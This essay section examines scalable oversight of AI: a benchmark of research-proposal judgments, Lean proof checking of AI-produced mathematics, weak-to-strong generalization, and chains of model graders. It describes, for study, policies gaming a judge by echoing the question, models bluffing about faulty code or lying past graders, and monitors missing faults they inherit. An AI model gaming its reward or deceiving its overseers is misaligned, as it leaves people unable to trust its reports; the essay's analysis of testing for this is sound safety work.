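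When one researcher preferred one of two proposals written for the same question, a colleague initially agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, and counting only preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs whose scores also differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the proposal labelled as better in 77% of these pairs.

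The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it in 60% of pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even that result is barely distinguishable from guessing. No other model did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

These scores may understate what both people and models can do. A reader of *TASTE* pointed out in a comment that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models could not search the web. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and did better with more reasoning.

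A judge's pattern of errors matters more for training than its overall accuracy. A judge that is right 60% of the time and errs at random still rewards good proposals more than bad ones. But Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs written for different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models overrated proposals that directly answered the question, even when instructed not to. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A policy trained against such a judge could earn reward by echoing the question, regardless of the research plan's quality.

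Human labels would not necessarily fix this. The researchers' discussions show that 17% of their disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, a mistake that more time could correct. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of what makes a project valuable. Nobody carried out the proposed projects to see who was right. A model that matched every label would therefore have learned to predict the judgments of ten researchers, much as the human simulator predicts those of the person watching the video.

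Models do far better when research produces a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). frmsaul argues that developers can delegate tasks with an easily verified score even to models they don't trust. People would still have to decide which scores are worth raising, and that judgement is closer to what *TASTE* measures.

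### Turning arguments into checkable proofs

One response is to make more work checkable. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before. The check is mechanical, and it rejects a wrong step even if every expert would have overlooked it.

Checking can also be fast. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours. It would be hard to find human reviewers who could check such an important result so quickly.

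OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems and acknowledged that not all of the results had Lean proofs, as Infobae reports. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, correcting proofs, assumptions and a citation. It found the problems in an internal audit, and a company representative said it had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that counts only the faults OpenAI had found by then. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that the company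 should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in code, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. For example, a theorem about every object with a certain property is trivially true if the code defines the property so strictly that no object has it. A policy that writes both the statement and the proof could learn to write statements that are easier to prove than the original problem. The developer can prevent this by supplying the statement, which is often much shorter than its proof and so easier for people to check.

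Proofs could also help with software, where a model can bluff by calling a faulty function correct. A checker could verify a proof that the program meets its specification, though people would have to get the specification right.

A developer could check whether this approach had failed by formalising a random sample of the papers without proof code. If 100 sampled papers all proved sound, the error rate among the rest would probably be below 3%. The sample has to include papers that are difficult to formalise, because errors are most likely to survive in those. For papers with proof code, a second team could translate the original problem into Lean without seeing the first translation, then try to prove that the two versions are equivalent. If they are not, at least one translation misstates the original problem.

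None of this helps with the vault. A program can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions are true, and one of them would be that the camera shows the truth.

### Learning honesty where the answers are known

Another approach is to train a model to be honest on questions that people can check and hope that it stays honest on the others. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They couldn't study people supervising models far more capable than themselves, so they had a small model supervise a large one. The small model labelled the training data, mistakes included, and the large model learned from those labels. They measured the result as

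performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the accuracy of the weak supervisor, S is that of the student, and C is the accuracy that the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 80% and the correctly trained student 90%, the student has recovered two-thirds of the gap. A student that copied all of its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

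On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the performance of GPT-3.5 when trained on labels from a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2. This required changing the training objective so that GPT-4 would favor its own confident answers over the labels. The method recovered much less of the gap at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does.

The result is somewhat encouraging because the student learned the task its supervisor was attempting instead of copying all of the supervisor's mistakes. But a small model's mistakes may be harder to imitate than a person's. A model trained on human writing has had extensive practice predicting what people believe, including their mistakes, so it may learn the human simulator more easily than it learns to imitate GPT-2.

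Methods that succeed in this kind of test may also fail elsewhere. Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. The agents recovered 97% of the gap with small open models in a controlled setting, but this success did not carry over outside that setting. Tokenfeed notes that Anthropic had chosen an unusually well-defined problem.

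Earlier results on whether training carries over to new settings are also mixed. Training with the Brier score improved calibration much less on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, and good behaviour learned in chat did not carry over to the programming tasks that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied.

A developer can look for failure by treating a checkable subject as if it were uncheckable, keeping all of it out of training and then testing the model on it. If honesty declines as the held-back tasks become harder or less like the training tasks, the developer has little reason to expect honesty on tasks that nobody can check. The most useful questions are ones that experts got confidently wrong and that were corrected only after the model's training data ended. An honest model that knows better should disagree with the experts, while a human simulator should repeat their mistake.

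The unverified mathematics manuscripts offer a test of this kind. Before anyone formalises them, a developer could ask a model how likely each proof is to contain a gap, then compare its answers with the later results from Lean. High confidence in a flawed proof might only mean that the model missed the flaw. But if the same model finds the gap as soon as someone asks it to refute the paper, ignorance is a poor explanation for its first answer, although it may have searched more thoroughly the second time.

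A long record of honest answers doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because the model may expect that somebody will eventually check them. Researchers could test how much its honesty depends on that expectation by giving copies of the model opposite beliefs about the grader, as in the o3 experiments.

### Using one model to check the next

People could check a model slightly more capable than they are, use it to check a stronger one, and so on. Each grader would then be only slightly less capable than the model it checks, and people might not need to check the most capable model themselves.

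The chain fails if any link fails. If each link has a 90% chance of catching a deceptive successor and failures are independent, a chain of five works with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Adding links makes each gap smaller but creates more places to fail, so some number of links is best, and even that chain may be unreliable.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each one oversaw a slightly stronger system. It treats oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rates models' ability on an Elo scale, where a player 400 points ahead expects to score about 91%. With the final system 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated success rate was about 52% in debate and between 9% and 14% in three other games, one of which involved finding backdoors hidden in code. These results show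 that small steps don't guarantee success, but the games are simplified versions of oversight, so the figures don't predict how often a real chain would fail.

Different models may also make the same mistakes. Suppose two graders each miss 10% of lies. If their misses are independent, only 1% of lies get past both. If the second grader misses half of the lies that the first one misses, 5% get past both, and training would make those lies more common. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes.

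A monitor can miss a fault that it shares with the model it watches. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are models trained to describe what another model's activations represent. They made one oracle from a version of OLMo-2 fixated on Italian food and another from a version fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to overlook the fixation it had inherited but caught the other one. The researchers found the same pattern in 20 models that had each learned a secret word. Building a monitor from a copy of the model it will watch is convenient because the copy already uses the same internal representations, but the monitor could also inherit the fault it needs to find.

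The experiment also suggests how to test a chain. The developer can plant lies or quirks, record which graders miss each one, and compare the number that all of them miss with the number expected if their errors were independent. If the actual number is much higher, extra graders add less protection than their individual detection rates suggest. The developer could also plant a fault in one model and use that model to check its successor, to see whether the successor corrects the fault or inherits it.

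This test is more informative when the graders have different origins. When a model from another developer, a person or a program gives a different answer from the chain, there is a specific answer to investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models from different developers learn from much of the same human text. Planted faults have a similar limit, since people can only plant the kinds of lies they have thought of.
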